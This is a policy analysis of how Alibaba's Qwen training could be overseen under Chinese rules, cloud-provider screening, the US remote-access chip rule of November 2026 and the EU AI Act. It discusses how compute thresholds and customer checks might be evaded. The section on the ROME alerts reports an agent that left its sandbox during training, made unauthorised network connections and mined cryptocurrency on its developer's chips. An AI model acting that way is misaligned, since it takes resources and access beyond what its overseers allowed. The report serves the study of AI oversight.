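China regulates developers mainly when they offer a model to the public. The Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require lawful sources of training data and hold providers responsible for the content their services produce. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, as a general chatbot clearly could, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. Alibaba went through this process before opening its chatbot, then called Tongyi Qianwen, to the public in September 2023.

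In 2024, regulators published a technical standard that turned these duties into tests. A developer has to sample its training data, filter out sources with too much illegal material, and test the model on a bank of at least 2,000 questions. The questions cover 31 risks, including political content, discrimination, infringement of other people's rights and inaccurate answers. These tests are a demanding review of what a chatbot tells its users, and they give Chinese regulators practical experience of testing models.

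The process is much less useful for overseeing training. The assessment takes place before public launch but after the developer has trained the model. The Measures also exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. If Alibaba trained a model larger than Qwen4-Max and used it only in its own laboratories, Alibaba wouldn't have to file under these rules until it offered the model to the public.

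A national standards committee published the AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and revised it a year later. It covers longer-term risks, including the misuse of AI to develop weapons and people losing control of advanced AI, and recommends measures for developers, service providers and users. The framework is guidance, so a company doesn't break the law by ignoring it.

### No duty based on the size of a run

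The Cybersecurity Law's duties for network operators don't depend on the size of a training run, and the 2023 Measures don't contain a compute threshold. Under these rules, neither Alibaba Cloud as the host nor the Qwen team as the developer has to report a run because it reaches a given amount of compute, such as 10²⁵ operations.

The first version of the Safety Governance Framework came closest to a published rule on size. It recommended registering AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacity reached "a certain threshold", but didn't specify a number or who would measure capacity. Chinese ministries also issue lower-level notices and give companies private instructions, so officials may receive information about large runs without a published rule on size.

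Under the 2023 Measures, a provider must cooperate with inspections and, when asked, explain the source, scale and type of its training data. The scale of the data is the only figure missing from the estimate of Qwen4-Max's training compute, so an inspector who obtained it could work out the approximate size of the run.

The answer would still come from Alibaba, and the inspector would have no outside host's bill to compare it with. The inspector would have to look at the original logs to be confident that the answer was right. Article 23 would help somewhat, because it requires Alibaba to keep its network logs for six months, whoever is using the machines.

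### Rival developers as customers

Alibaba Cloud also hosts companies that compete with Qwen. In October 2023 it said that half of China's large-model companies ran on its cloud, and named Baichuan, Zhipu and 01.AI among those that trained their models there. This was a marketing claim and is now three years old, but such companies had good reason to use Alibaba. It had Nvidia chips, which were scarce, and it invested in several start-ups partly by giving them cloud credits.

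The best recent evidence concerns Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models and has Alibaba as an investor. Global Times reported that M890 supernodes "supported" Kimi K3, which suggests that Moonshot used Alibaba's chips in some way. Mint lists Kimi K3.1 among the models that Alibaba compared with Qwen4-Max when it launched Qwen4-Max, so Moonshot is Alibaba's customer, investment and competitor.

The contract terms help explain why it is hard to name more. They treat a customer's purchase of Lingjun services as confidential, along with the type of equipment and its technical specifications. A developer that revealed which Alibaba cluster it had used could owe damages. The terms allow disclosure when the law requires it, so Chinese authorities can still obtain this information, while researchers and foreign governments can't.

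Alibaba can learn useful information about its rivals even from ordinary billing. Suppose a competitor's bill implies a training run of about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations, the same as the estimate for Qwen4-Max. If the competitor's last model had 50 billion active parameters and the new one is similar in size, Alibaba can infer that the new model was trained on about 57 trillion tokens. Alibaba can also roughly predict when the model will come out from when the run started.

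Full provider-side screening would reveal more, because a competitor would have to explain the purpose of the run, give notice before it reached a threshold and perhaps describe its safety tests. Alibaba could use these details to time its own releases or decide how much computing to give the next Qwen model. Screening would also give Alibaba a respectable reason to delay a rival. It could ask for more documents, classify an unusual job as abnormal, or leave a developer off the approved list while chips were short, and the developer would struggle to prove that Alibaba had done so to favor Qwen.

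Alibaba has reasons to behave well. It wants to sell far more computing to outside customers, and AI developers would leave if they believed its laboratories were studying their bills. It also owns shares in companies such as Moonshot, so it benefits if they succeed. But leaving wouldn't solve the problem for most developers, because the other large cloud providers in China (ByteDance, Huawei, Tencent and Baidu) all build language models too.

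The standard contract gives a competitor's secrets limited protection. A customer's chip counts and hours of use aren't "user business data" under the agreement, which covers only the data a customer stores and processes. They may well count as confidential information, which only staff involved in the business may see and which Alibaba may use only for purposes related to the agreement. That should keep a competitor's usage figures from the Qwen team, although the competitor has no obvious way to check.

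The terms also expose customers to more liability than Alibaba Cloud. Under the standard agreement, Alibaba Cloud isn't liable for a customer's lost profits or other indirect losses, and caps its total liability at twelve months of the customer's fees. Under the Lingjun terms, a customer that breaks confidentiality is liable for all of Alibaba's losses, including lost business opportunities and expected profits. A large developer can probably negotiate better terms. On the standard terms, though, a start-up whose plans reached the Qwen team could lose its lead over Qwen and be unable to claim most of what that lead was worth.

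### What Alibaba promises about its own models

When Alibaba's own laboratories are the customer, outsiders have to rely largely on what the company says about its safety work. In December 2024, Alibaba and 16 other Chinese companies signed voluntary commitments drawn up by a national industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models by simulating attacks, protect their data and infrastructure, and be more open about their work. The promises are sensible but too general for anyone to tell whether a particular training run broke them.

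The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, gave Alibaba Cloud a D− in the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, the lowest overall mark among the eight developers it graded. The index relies heavily on what companies publish or tell the institute, so the low grade may partly reflect how little Alibaba discloses. The grade also predates Qwen4-Max by almost a year.

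Alibaba says Qwen4-Max's protections against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse rely on special datasets and further training, Mint reported. The company also says the model can find weaknesses in software and suggest repairs, but is designed to refuse to help with attacks. Alibaba says it tried to filter offensive skills out of the training data while keeping defensive ones.

Separating attack from defence in this way is difficult, because finding a serious flaw in a program is much of an attacker's work, and the person asking the model to find it may not say what the answer is for. For outsiders to judge the safeguards, Alibaba would need to publish how often the model refuses dangerous requests and how well the refusals hold up against attempts to get round them. Without a technical report or model card, outsiders have only the company's description of the safeguards.

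All of these measures are also meant to control what the model does for users. They provide little protection during training, when the model may already be running programs on Alibaba's own machines.

### The ROME alerts

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes something that went wrong at that stage in the development of ROME, an AI agent that Alibaba-affiliated teams built on a Qwen3 model. An agent uses software tools to carry out tasks over many steps. The teams trained ROME by having it attempt such tasks inside a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it away from other systems.

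Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall reported a burst of security violations coming from the training servers. The researchers hadn't noticed anything wrong in their training data. They first suspected an ordinary security problem, such as a misconfigured network or an outside intruder, but the violations kept recurring in different runs without a clear pattern.

The team then compared the times of the firewall alerts with its training records. The alerts coincided with periods when the agent was using tools and running code. ROME had gone beyond the sandbox, made unauthorised network connections and used some of the training chips to mine cryptocurrency. Nobody had asked it to do any of this, and its tasks didn't require it.

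The researchers searched the logs of the whole dataset for similar behaviour and sorted what they found into three groups: safety and security, controllability, and trustworthiness. They built a system to create test tasks with hidden dangers and trained the agent on examples that avoided those dangers. They also published an account of the incident and wrote that current models remained "markedly underdeveloped in safety, security, and controllability".

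According to the paper, the team misdiagnosed the first alarm, and the behaviour recurred over several runs before anyone connected it with ROME. Press coverage simplified the episode. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) reported that alarms went off and the agent was stopped.

The case is good evidence that self-screening can work. The group's own cloud security system detected something its developers had missed, and the developers took the warning seriously. The sandbox software was supposed to control the agent's network access, and when it failed, the firewall provided a second layer of protection. Integration also let the team match the cloud's alerts with its own detailed training records, which an outside host wouldn't normally have been able to read.

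The size of the run played no part in the discovery. The team gave ROME about 800 billion tokens of additional pre-training and compared its performance with that of models with more than 100 billion parameters. Even if ROME had 100 billion active parameters, which is certainly too high, this stage would have taken less than 5 × 10²³ operations, about a thirty-fifth of the estimate for Qwen4-Max. The figure excludes reinforcement learning and the original training of the Qwen3 model, but screening only the largest runs would almost certainly have missed ROME.

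However, everyone at Alibaba wanted this behaviour to stop, because it wasted chips, raised costs and exposed the company to legal trouble. The staff who followed up the alerts weren't opposing anything their managers wanted, so we can't infer from this case whether the cloud division would challenge a training run that the chief executive had approved and that was behaving as planned. A firewall wouldn't flag such a run, because it detects forbidden network traffic, and even an enormous run wouldn't produce any if it kept to its assigned machines.

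The paper also doesn't say how often such incidents happen, how long the behaviour went on before the first alert, or how much computing power the agent diverted. Its account of the incident doesn't mention a report to a regulator. Article 27 of the Cybersecurity Law requires operators to report incidents that endanger cybersecurity, but it was written with viruses, attacks and intrusions in mind, and it is uncertain whether an agent misusing its own developer's servers would count. The public knows about ROME's behaviour because the researchers chose to describe it, and another team could have left a similar incident out of its paper.

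## Alibaba as a tenant abroad and the US rule of November 2026

Alibaba has trained Qwen on other companies' computers as well as its own. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were among the Chinese companies training their newest language models in South-East Asian data centres, where they could use Nvidia chips that the United States wouldn't let them buy. Because other companies owned the data centres, these training runs had an outside host, which screening by cloud providers requires. In November 2026 the US government restricted how much computing such hosts could give Chinese tenants, and made checks on the tenants' ownership almost unavoidable.

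### The reports from South-East Asia

Two people with direct knowledge of the matter told the Financial Times that offshore training had increased steadily since April 2025, when the Trump administration restricted sales of the H20, the weaker chip that Nvidia made for China. The Irish Times republished the article as *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025). In it, a data-centre operator in Singapore called the move offshore an obvious choice and said it was "all legally compliant". Reuters reported in *China’s tech giants move AI model training overseas to access Nvidia chips* (2025) that it couldn't immediately verify the Financial Times report and that Nvidia declined to comment.

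The Chinese companies usually rented from non-Chinese operators, according to International Business Times UK's *Alibaba and ByteDance Move AI Training To Southeast Asia* (2025). DeepSeek was an exception because it had bought a large stock of Nvidia chips before the bans and trained its model in China. Jacobs reported in *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore* that the rented clusters were in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia and that "portions" of the large training runs took place there.

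Two anonymous sources are thin evidence, and the coverage doesn't identify a Qwen model, a building or a number of chips. But the account is plausible because Alibaba had a strong reason to look abroad. By the rough estimate for Qwen4-Max, a run that 10,000 H100s could finish in 50 days would take the same number of H20s about a year. The account is also consistent with Yuan's later remark that the company mostly rents its overseas capacity. Alibaba doesn't appear to have publicly confirmed or denied the report.

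Some of the work would have had to stay in China, because the country's Personal Information Protection Law restricts the transfer of personal data abroad. Large transfers need an official security assessment. For example, if Alibaba wanted to adapt Qwen to a Chinese bank's customer records, it would normally do so in China. Pre-training is easier to move because it relies mostly on public text, code and synthetic data. It has also traditionally needed the largest clusters.

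### Why renting seemed lawful

Export controls traditionally apply to goods, software and technology sent abroad. When a company in Hangzhou rents time on a chip in Malaysia, the chip stays there. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, had earlier advised that selling computing capacity fell outside them because the provider ships nothing to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

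The Biden administration tried to close this gap in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. Jacobs reported that the rule would have barred overseas leasing of restricted computing to Chinese customers. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule.

BIS left in place a warning that supplying chips to a data centre that trains models for Chinese companies was a "red flag" for possible military-intelligence use or use in weapons of mass destruction, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). A foreign company that trained a model that could support such uses for a Chinese customer risked being added to the Entity List, which restricts access to US technology. An ordinary commercial training run for Alibaba was therefore not banned, but the data centre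 had reason to ask how the model would be used.

BIS now claims that much of this business was always unlawful. Since 2023 its rules have required a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered in China. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes the preamble to the new rule, where BIS claims this phrase always covered chips for a data centre whose main remote user is a Chinese company with more than 50% of the computing. BIS advises companies that broke the requirement to report themselves.

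The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) ridicules this as a retroactive ban, and the criticism is fair. BIS's earlier advice suggested that renting was allowed, and it had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it power over remote access. Congress hasn't passed the bill, and WilmerHale doubts whether BIS has the legal authority for every part of its new rule. Most of the industry understood the rules in 2025 to allow renting, but the operator of a data centre that rented most of its chips to Alibaba can no longer be sure that this was lawful.

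### Owned and leased capacity

The reports show that Alibaba trains Qwen at least partly on leased machines, but "portions" of a run could mean most of the pre-training or a few weeks of experiments. Alibaba has not disclosed how much of Qwen4-Max it trained on leased machines.

The owner of the machines used abroad had its own records of the work, but US rules at the time didn't require it to add up a tenant's training compute or report a large training run. Malaysia only began to ask for more in November 2026, when its trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use (The Vanguard USA, 2026).

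### The rule of 19 November 2026

BIS's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls* announced an interim final rule on remote access to advanced chips, which the agency published on 19 November 2026. Such a rule takes effect at once, while the public can still comment on it. Anyone who exports advanced chips or servers, or transfers them within a foreign country, now needs a licence if they know the hardware will go to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". TPP, or total processing performance, measures a chip's speed, and the aggregate is the sum for all the chips.

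The control applies to data centres in every foreign country. It covers companies headquartered in China, including Hong Kong, and companies elsewhere whose ultimate parent is Chinese, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). It also covers companies from Macau, Russia, Iran and other countries under a US arms embargo.

Several provisions are meant to stop companies from avoiding the limit. BIS adds together "linked data centres", separate sites that share work as a single pool, even if only a digital network connects them. It also counts indirect access. If a Singaporean company rents the chips and uses them to train a model for Alibaba, BIS counts the computing as if Alibaba had rented it, according to The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026).

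The rule also covers chips already abroad. A data centre that bought its chips for local customers needs authorisation if it later gives Chinese companies more than the limit, as The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer, even though the chips have not moved. Data centres run by American companies are not exempt, according to WilmerHale.

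A chip seller must obtain the data centre's know-your-customer checks and be able to show them to BIS. Those checks must cover who directly or indirectly owns or controls each customer. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the problem before the sale.

The rule resembles the scheme that Egan and Heim proposed in 2023, but differs in two important ways. They wanted the host to report high-risk customers to the government, whereas the rule mainly makes the host answer to its chip supplier. They also wanted the host to understand what a large job was for, but under the rule, where the customer is headquartered matters much more than what it is training. A harmless weather model for a Chinese company would count towards the limit just as Qwen would.

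The exception for "commercial recommender systems" is the main case in which it matters what the computing is used for. These systems rank or suggest products and content, as Alibaba's shopping sites do. The supplier must tell BIS which Chinese company is using the computing, how much it gets and what checks the supplier made. The exception excludes any system that generates text, images or software, so a Qwen shopping assistant would probably not qualify, even if it only recommended products.

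A separate provision requires a licence for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, whether or not the data centre has Chinese customers. BIS considers chips sent to these countries especially likely to be diverted to China. Companies with a US headquarters or parent don't need this licence if their suppliers file monthly reports.

Data centres that were already giving Chinese companies a "significant volume" of computing have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence or face future export restrictions. BIS didn't define "significant", though A&O Shearman thinks it reasonable to expect the term to include anything above 12 million TPP. Operators must hold the licence by that date, so one that applies in February may be too late. BIS says it will decide case by case.

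### What 12 million TPP buys

A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For an Nvidia H100:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

An operator can therefore provide 757 H100s and stay just under the limit. Newer chips don't help the operator much because their TPP is higher. The National Law Review calculates that 334 of Nvidia's B200s would exceed the limit. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer import 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the new limit.

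At 40% utilisation, 757 H100s perform about 3.0 × 10¹⁷ useful operations a second. The times below use that speed and the earlier estimates of training compute.

| Training job | Estimated operations | Time on 757 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| ROME's additional pre-training | Less than 5 × 10²³ | Less than 20 days |
| Qwen3-235B | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | About 6 months |
| Qwen4-Max, assuming 40 trillion tokens | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | About 660 days |
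| A 10-trillion-parameter Qwen 5, on the same assumptions | 7 × 10²⁵ | More than 7 years |

Training with 8-bit arithmetic could roughly halve these times. Even so, Alibaba would need almost a year to pre-train a model like Qwen4-Max, and its rivals would probably have released several new models by then.

The US limit applies to computing speed, whereas Egan and Heim's threshold applied to the total computing a developer used. A tenant could exceed their threshold by running a cluster within the US limit for long enough. The rule therefore makes flagship pre-training impractical but still allows experiments, smaller models and the kind of agent training that produced ROME's unauthorised crypto-mining. It also restricts inference. If Alibaba rents Nvidia chips in Thailand to run Qwen for Thai customers, those chips count towards the limit because the tenant is still a Chinese company.

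The limit seems to apply to the combined access of a data centre's Chinese customers. According to WilmerHale, BIS adds up the access that all companies covered by the rule receive at one site or across linked sites. If Alibaba and ByteDance each rented 400 H100s in the same building, neither would reach the limit of 12 million TPP alone, but together they would put their landlord over it.

### Staying just under the limit

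Suppose a Malaysian company rents Alibaba all 700 H100s in a hall. The hall is below 12 million TPP, but Alibaba is its only user, so BIS's reading of the 2023 control would still apply. To avoid both controls, Alibaba would have to rent no more than 757 H100s and no more than half of the data centre's computing. It could, for example, rent 700 chips in a hall with 2,000, if other Chinese tenants didn't push the total over the limit.

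Alibaba might try to rent many small clusters instead. It would need 14 to match the 10,000 H100s estimated for Qwen4-Max. To train one model in the usual way, the sites would have to exchange corrections after every step, which would make them linked data centres. Frequent exchanges over long distances would also slow the run.

Reinforcement learning is a harder case. Fourteen sites could each generate answers to different problems and send the text to a cluster in China, which would adjust the model's weights. BIS would probably argue that the sites were sharing one workload. But if 14 different companies owned them, each would see only its own bills and might not know about the other 13. The licence requirement depends on what the seller or operator knows or has reason to know, so dividing the work among different owners could weaken that requirement even if it didn't make the arrangement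 lawful.

### Shell companies

As written, the rule is strict about customers that hide their Chinese connections. A company registered in Singapore counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is in Hangzhou. If it has no Chinese owner but trains a model for Alibaba, the provision on indirect access applies. A spin-off could still fall under the rule, because the checks cover control as well as ownership.

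It is hard to find out whether a customer is acting for Alibaba. A shell company could name a local director, present a plausible business plan and keep its agreement with Alibaba secret. The data centre could tell from its meters that a job was very large, but not whom it was for. Under the rule, refusing to provide information creates a presumption against the seller, but giving a convincing false answer does not.

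The extra licence for the five countries gives BIS another chance to catch such a scheme, since it can ask about the data centre before the chips arrive. It can't do this for every chip already installed there. The threat of losing future supplies may persuade an operator to investigate a suspicious tenant, though it will matter less to one with no plans to expand.

The new control doesn't apply to chips in US data centres because they haven't left the country, the National Law Review points out. Under this rule alone, Alibaba could rent a larger Nvidia cluster in Texas than in Malaysia. A 2024 US proposal to make American cloud providers identify their foreign customers would have addressed part of this gap, but the government never finished it. Alibaba is still very unlikely to train a flagship Qwen model in Texas because of other laws and political pressure, and if it did, US authorities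 could at least compel the American host to hand over its records.

### Data centres that Alibaba owns

Alibaba needs a licence to buy advanced American chips, in any quantity, for a data centre it owns abroad. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) dates this requirement to November 2023, and BIS confirmed in May 2026 that it was still in force. The requirement applies to Chinese companies everywhere outside the United States, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026). A&O Shearman reports that BIS will generally presume that it should refuse such licences, except for some lower-performance chips.

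The same would be true if Alibaba rented an empty hall and installed its own servers. Alibaba therefore gains little by choosing one country over another. In September 2026 it announced its first cloud regions in Turkey, Finland and the Netherlands and plans to expand in Malaysia, Germany, the United Arab Emirates, France and Hong Kong, according to The Business Times' *Alibaba to add data centres in Europe, Middle East amid AI push*. Finland isn't one of the five countries with added licensing, but a data centre there still can't sell Alibaba unlimited time on H100s, and Alibaba can't freely import its own.

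Alibaba could fill those sites with Zhenwu chips. According to Mondaq, BIS warned in May 2025 that using advanced Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend, risked violating US rules. That warning might worry a foreign partner or customer. The new rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to get advanced processors made abroad. This would affect T-Head if it relied on a foreign factory, but Alibaba hasn't disclosed who will make the V900.

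The rule has the least effect on clusters in China that run on Zhenwu chips. Alibaba designs them, owns the computers and trains the model, so there is no American seller to demand customer records and no foreign landlord to keep them. BIS could claim authority over some of the chips because they were made with American technology, but it would have no practical way to learn what Alibaba was training.

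The United States also tried to make Chinese buyers screen their customers. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a January rule, allowed case-by-case approval of some chip sales to China, including Nvidia's H200. As a condition of sale, the Federal Register text requires the buyer to use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to prevent unauthorised remote access. If Alibaba bought H200s on these terms, it would have to screen outsiders who wanted to use them. The condition is poorly suited to checking Qwen, because the Qwen laboratories belong to Alibaba, which would be the authorised buyer. Nvidia has since said it is no longer shipping the H200 to China, according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*.

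### Allegations of military ties

Some US officials distrust Alibaba for reasons beyond where it is headquartered. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported on a White House memo alleging that Alibaba had supported Chinese military operations against American targets and given the Chinese authorities access to customer data. The newspaper couldn't independently verify the claims, and Alibaba called them nonsense.

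Later that month, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon had concluded Alibaba belonged on its list of companies helping the Chinese military, known as the 1260H list. The Pentagon posted an updated list that included Alibaba in February 2026, then withdrew it the same day. Alibaba denied that it was a Chinese military company and threatened legal action.

The allegations matter mainly for Alibaba's role as a host, because a cloud provider that passed customer data to the military would be a risky place for other developers to keep secrets. They also mattered to its landlords under the May 2025 policy, which singled out military-intelligence uses. But the government hasn't published the evidence in the memo, so outsiders can't judge how strong it is.

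Being on the 1260H list would damage Alibaba's reputation and restrict its dealings with the Pentagon, but wouldn't itself stop Alibaba from renting chips. The November rule applies to Alibaba because its headquarters are in China, whether or not the allegations against it are true.

### What Chinese companies stand to lose

On the day the rule took effect, Alibaba said the rule could affect some of its data-centre expansion abroad and that it was still assessing the consequences, CNA reported. Wu said the same day that Alibaba might lower its 20-gigawatt target. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, was blunter, saying the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay the training of Tencent's next models.

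These companies have an interest in criticising the rule, but they were speaking to investors, whom they normally prefer to reassure. James Chai, a researcher at the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore, agreed that the rule would cut off a huge portion of Chinese firms' computing. The Chinese government called it "economic coercion".

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated in October 2026 that remote access to overseas data centres could account for about a third of China's AI computing by the end of 2027. If the rule removed that third, the remaining capacity would have to grow by half to replace it. The loss should be smaller, since BIS may grant some licences and each unlinked site can still provide up to 12 million TPP to Chinese customers. The estimate predates the rule, and because it covers the whole country, it doesn't show what share of Alibaba's computing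 is abroad.

The data centres may lose important tenants. South-East Asia attracted investment partly because it was willing to do business with both the US and China, according to The Straits Times' *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test*. An operator that wants more Nvidia chips now has to prove to its supplier that it isn't giving Chinese customers too much use of the chips it already has.

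### A loophole, or the last outside host

Supporters of the rule can point out that it made little sense to stop Alibaba from buying an H100 while letting it rent 10,000. The two sources in the Financial Times report said that offshore training grew after Washington restricted the H20, as we would expect if renting was a substitute for buying. Price was no obstacle either, since renting chips for a run the size of Qwen4-Max's costs only an estimated $24 million. If the aim is to slow Chinese developers, the rule closes a real loophole.

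Critics can reply that the rule will push training onto Chinese chips in Chinese data centres. Lau expects all Chinese developers to rely on domestic suppliers in the longer run. Alibaba already expected T-Head to supply most of its new AI computing from 2027, so the rule would speed up this change more than cause it. But the rule removes a reason to keep some of the largest training runs abroad, on machines another company owns.

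Foreign governments would lose a potential source of evidence that nobody was using much. The operators in Singapore and Malaysia had useful records, but there is no public evidence that they regularly gave any government information about Qwen's training. The new rule requires much better checks on who the tenants are, and also gives the largest Chinese tenants a reason to leave.

BIS could grant a licence that lets Alibaba keep a large cluster in Malaysia on condition that the owner records each run and lets BIS inspect the records. Foreign officials would then know more about that training than about anything Alibaba does in Hangzhou. Alibaba might reject those terms because they would reveal its plans to the US government. If BIS refuses licences, large Qwen runs on leased Nvidia chips abroad will have to end, and the data centres' owners will have no such runs to report.

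The rule will probably slow Alibaba down for the next year or two. Wu expects chips to be scarcest in 2027 and 2028, and any training run that moves back to China will compete with cloud customers for machines. The delay should shrink as T-Head produces more and better chips. By then, Alibaba may have little reason to train Qwen on anyone else's computers, even if the United States relaxes the rule.

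## What could replace customer screening for an in-house developer

If Alibaba trains Qwen on its own chips in its own Chinese data centres, no outside host has records of the training. Governments could instead make Alibaba report its training, require independent checks inside the company, measure the data centres from outside, or rely on the Chinese state and ask it to share what it learns.

### Reporting duties on the developer

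The European Union's AI Act regulates the company that develops a model, regardless of who owns the computers. The Act calls the developer, not the cloud company, the "provider".

Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Such a model is classed as posing systemic risk, meaning a risk specific to the most advanced models that could significantly affect the EU market, for example by harming public health or security. Its developer must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect both the model and its physical infrastructure from attack. For Qwen, that infrastructure would include Alibaba's own data centres.

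According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer should estimate its training compute before the main run starts, because it has to plan and reserve the chips anyway. If the estimate is above the threshold, the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission, giving the number of operations to two significant figures and the method used to estimate it. A developer whose estimate is below the threshold has to keep tracking the total as training continues.

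A developer can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but it has to prove this, and pointing to its safeguards isn't enough. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it falls below the threshold. The criteria, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, include the number of parameters, the size of the dataset, and, where the number of training operations is unknown, the cost, time or energy of training.

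#### Whether Qwen4-Max is above the threshold

Alibaba has published Qwen4-Max's active parameters but not its training tokens, so the answer depends on the token count. With 71 billion active parameters, the model reaches the threshold at:

10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 71 billion) ≈ 23.5 trillion tokens

| Training tokens | Reason for choosing this number | Estimated operations | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 trillion | Same as Qwen2.5 | 7.7 × 10²⁴ | No |
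| 23.5 trillion | Break-even point | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | Borderline |
| 36 trillion | Same as Qwen3 and Qwen3-Max | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| 40 trillion | Assumption used for the earlier estimates | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | Yes |

Qwen4-Max is probably above the threshold. To stay below it, Alibaba would have had to use about a third less text than it used for Qwen3-Max a year earlier. The table also covers only pre-training, whereas the Act counts fine-tuning and synthetic data generation too. Even with 18 trillion tokens, the total would pass 10²⁵ if those stages added about 30%.

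The case is stronger for Qwen3.8-Max, which has about 95 billion active parameters and would reach the threshold at 17.5 trillion tokens. Alibaba opened that model's weights, but this wouldn't exempt it, because the Act exempts openly licensed models from some transparency duties only if they don't pose systemic risk.

#### How the Act reaches a company in Hangzhou

The Act applies to any developer that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Selling access over the internet counts, and so does a free download offered as part of a business. A developer from outside the EU must first appoint a representative in the EU.

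Qwen3.8-Max meets this test easily, since Europeans can download it. For Qwen4-Max, the evidence is good but indirect. TecAdmin lists prices for access through Singapore and Virginia, with no European location, but the Act doesn't require the servers to be in Europe. Alibaba Cloud has a contact point for its EU users, and Qwen Cloud's *Data Processing Addendum* refers to EU privacy law, so Alibaba is evidently prepared to sell AI services to Europeans.

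The Commission's enforcement powers over these developers began on 2 August 2026. On 29 August its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions on safety and about 20 received questions on copyright. Several Chinese companies were among the recipients, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), but the Commission hasn't named them, so it is unclear whether Alibaba was one.

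The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. If the June quarter of 2026 was typical, 3% of Alibaba's annual revenue is about 32 billion yuan ($4.8 billion), about 200 times the estimated cost of Qwen4-Max's main training run. Unlike the fines in China's Cybersecurity Law, this fine is large enough to influence a decision about a flagship model.

#### What Alibaba has done about the Act

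As of September 2026, Alibaba was not on the list of signatories in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had signed the whole code, and xAI had signed the chapter on safety and security. The code is a voluntary way for developers to show compliance. Those that don't sign may receive more requests for information and demands for access to their models, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations*.

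The Act also requires every developer on the EU market, including those with open models, to publish a summary of its training data on an official template, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*. The template requires details such as the main public datasets and the websites that supplied the most text. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen/Wan* (2026), a disclosure statement from January, is much vaguer. It lists public web pages, data from partners, paid annotators and synthetic data, but names no dataset and gives no compute figure. It doesn't mention the Act, and its date suggests that Alibaba wrote it for a Californian law on training data that took effect that month.

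Alibaba doesn't appear to have announced that it has notified the Commission of any model, though it may have done so privately. It has also disclosed little about its compute. Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report*, which a Stanford University research centre based mainly on the Qwen3 documents, gave the company no marks for disclosing training compute, hardware, energy use or how it divides computing among its teams. Alibaba did get a mark for naming its compute provider, because one sentence describes Alibaba Cloud as Qwen's developer. That mark was generous, since the sentence doesn't identify who owned the machines.

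#### Getting round the threshold

A developer could report a false number. If Alibaba reported half its true token count, as in the earlier example of an understated Qwen run, the Commission would have no bill from a separate host to check it against. The Commission can demand documents and then evaluate the model. An evaluation would show what the model can do, which matters more than the number of operations, but it wouldn't show how many chips Alibaba had used.

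Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, is a less promising way to keep a model's compute total low. Training the small model takes little compute, but the large model's compute counts towards the small model's total, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

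More efficient training is a bigger problem because it is legal. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) argues that efficiency, distillation and reinforcement learning all undermine compute thresholds. DeepSeek-V3, for example, competed with the leading models of its time, though its pre-training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations by the same rule of thumb, a third of the EU threshold. The Commission can change the threshold, but it will always be reacting to methods developers already use.

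Alibaba could also keep a model out of Europe. The Act's definition excludes models in research and development before they reach the market, so a powerful system used only in Alibaba's laboratories in China would probably fall outside the definition. The Commission therefore has leverage mainly over products that Alibaba wants to sell to Europeans.

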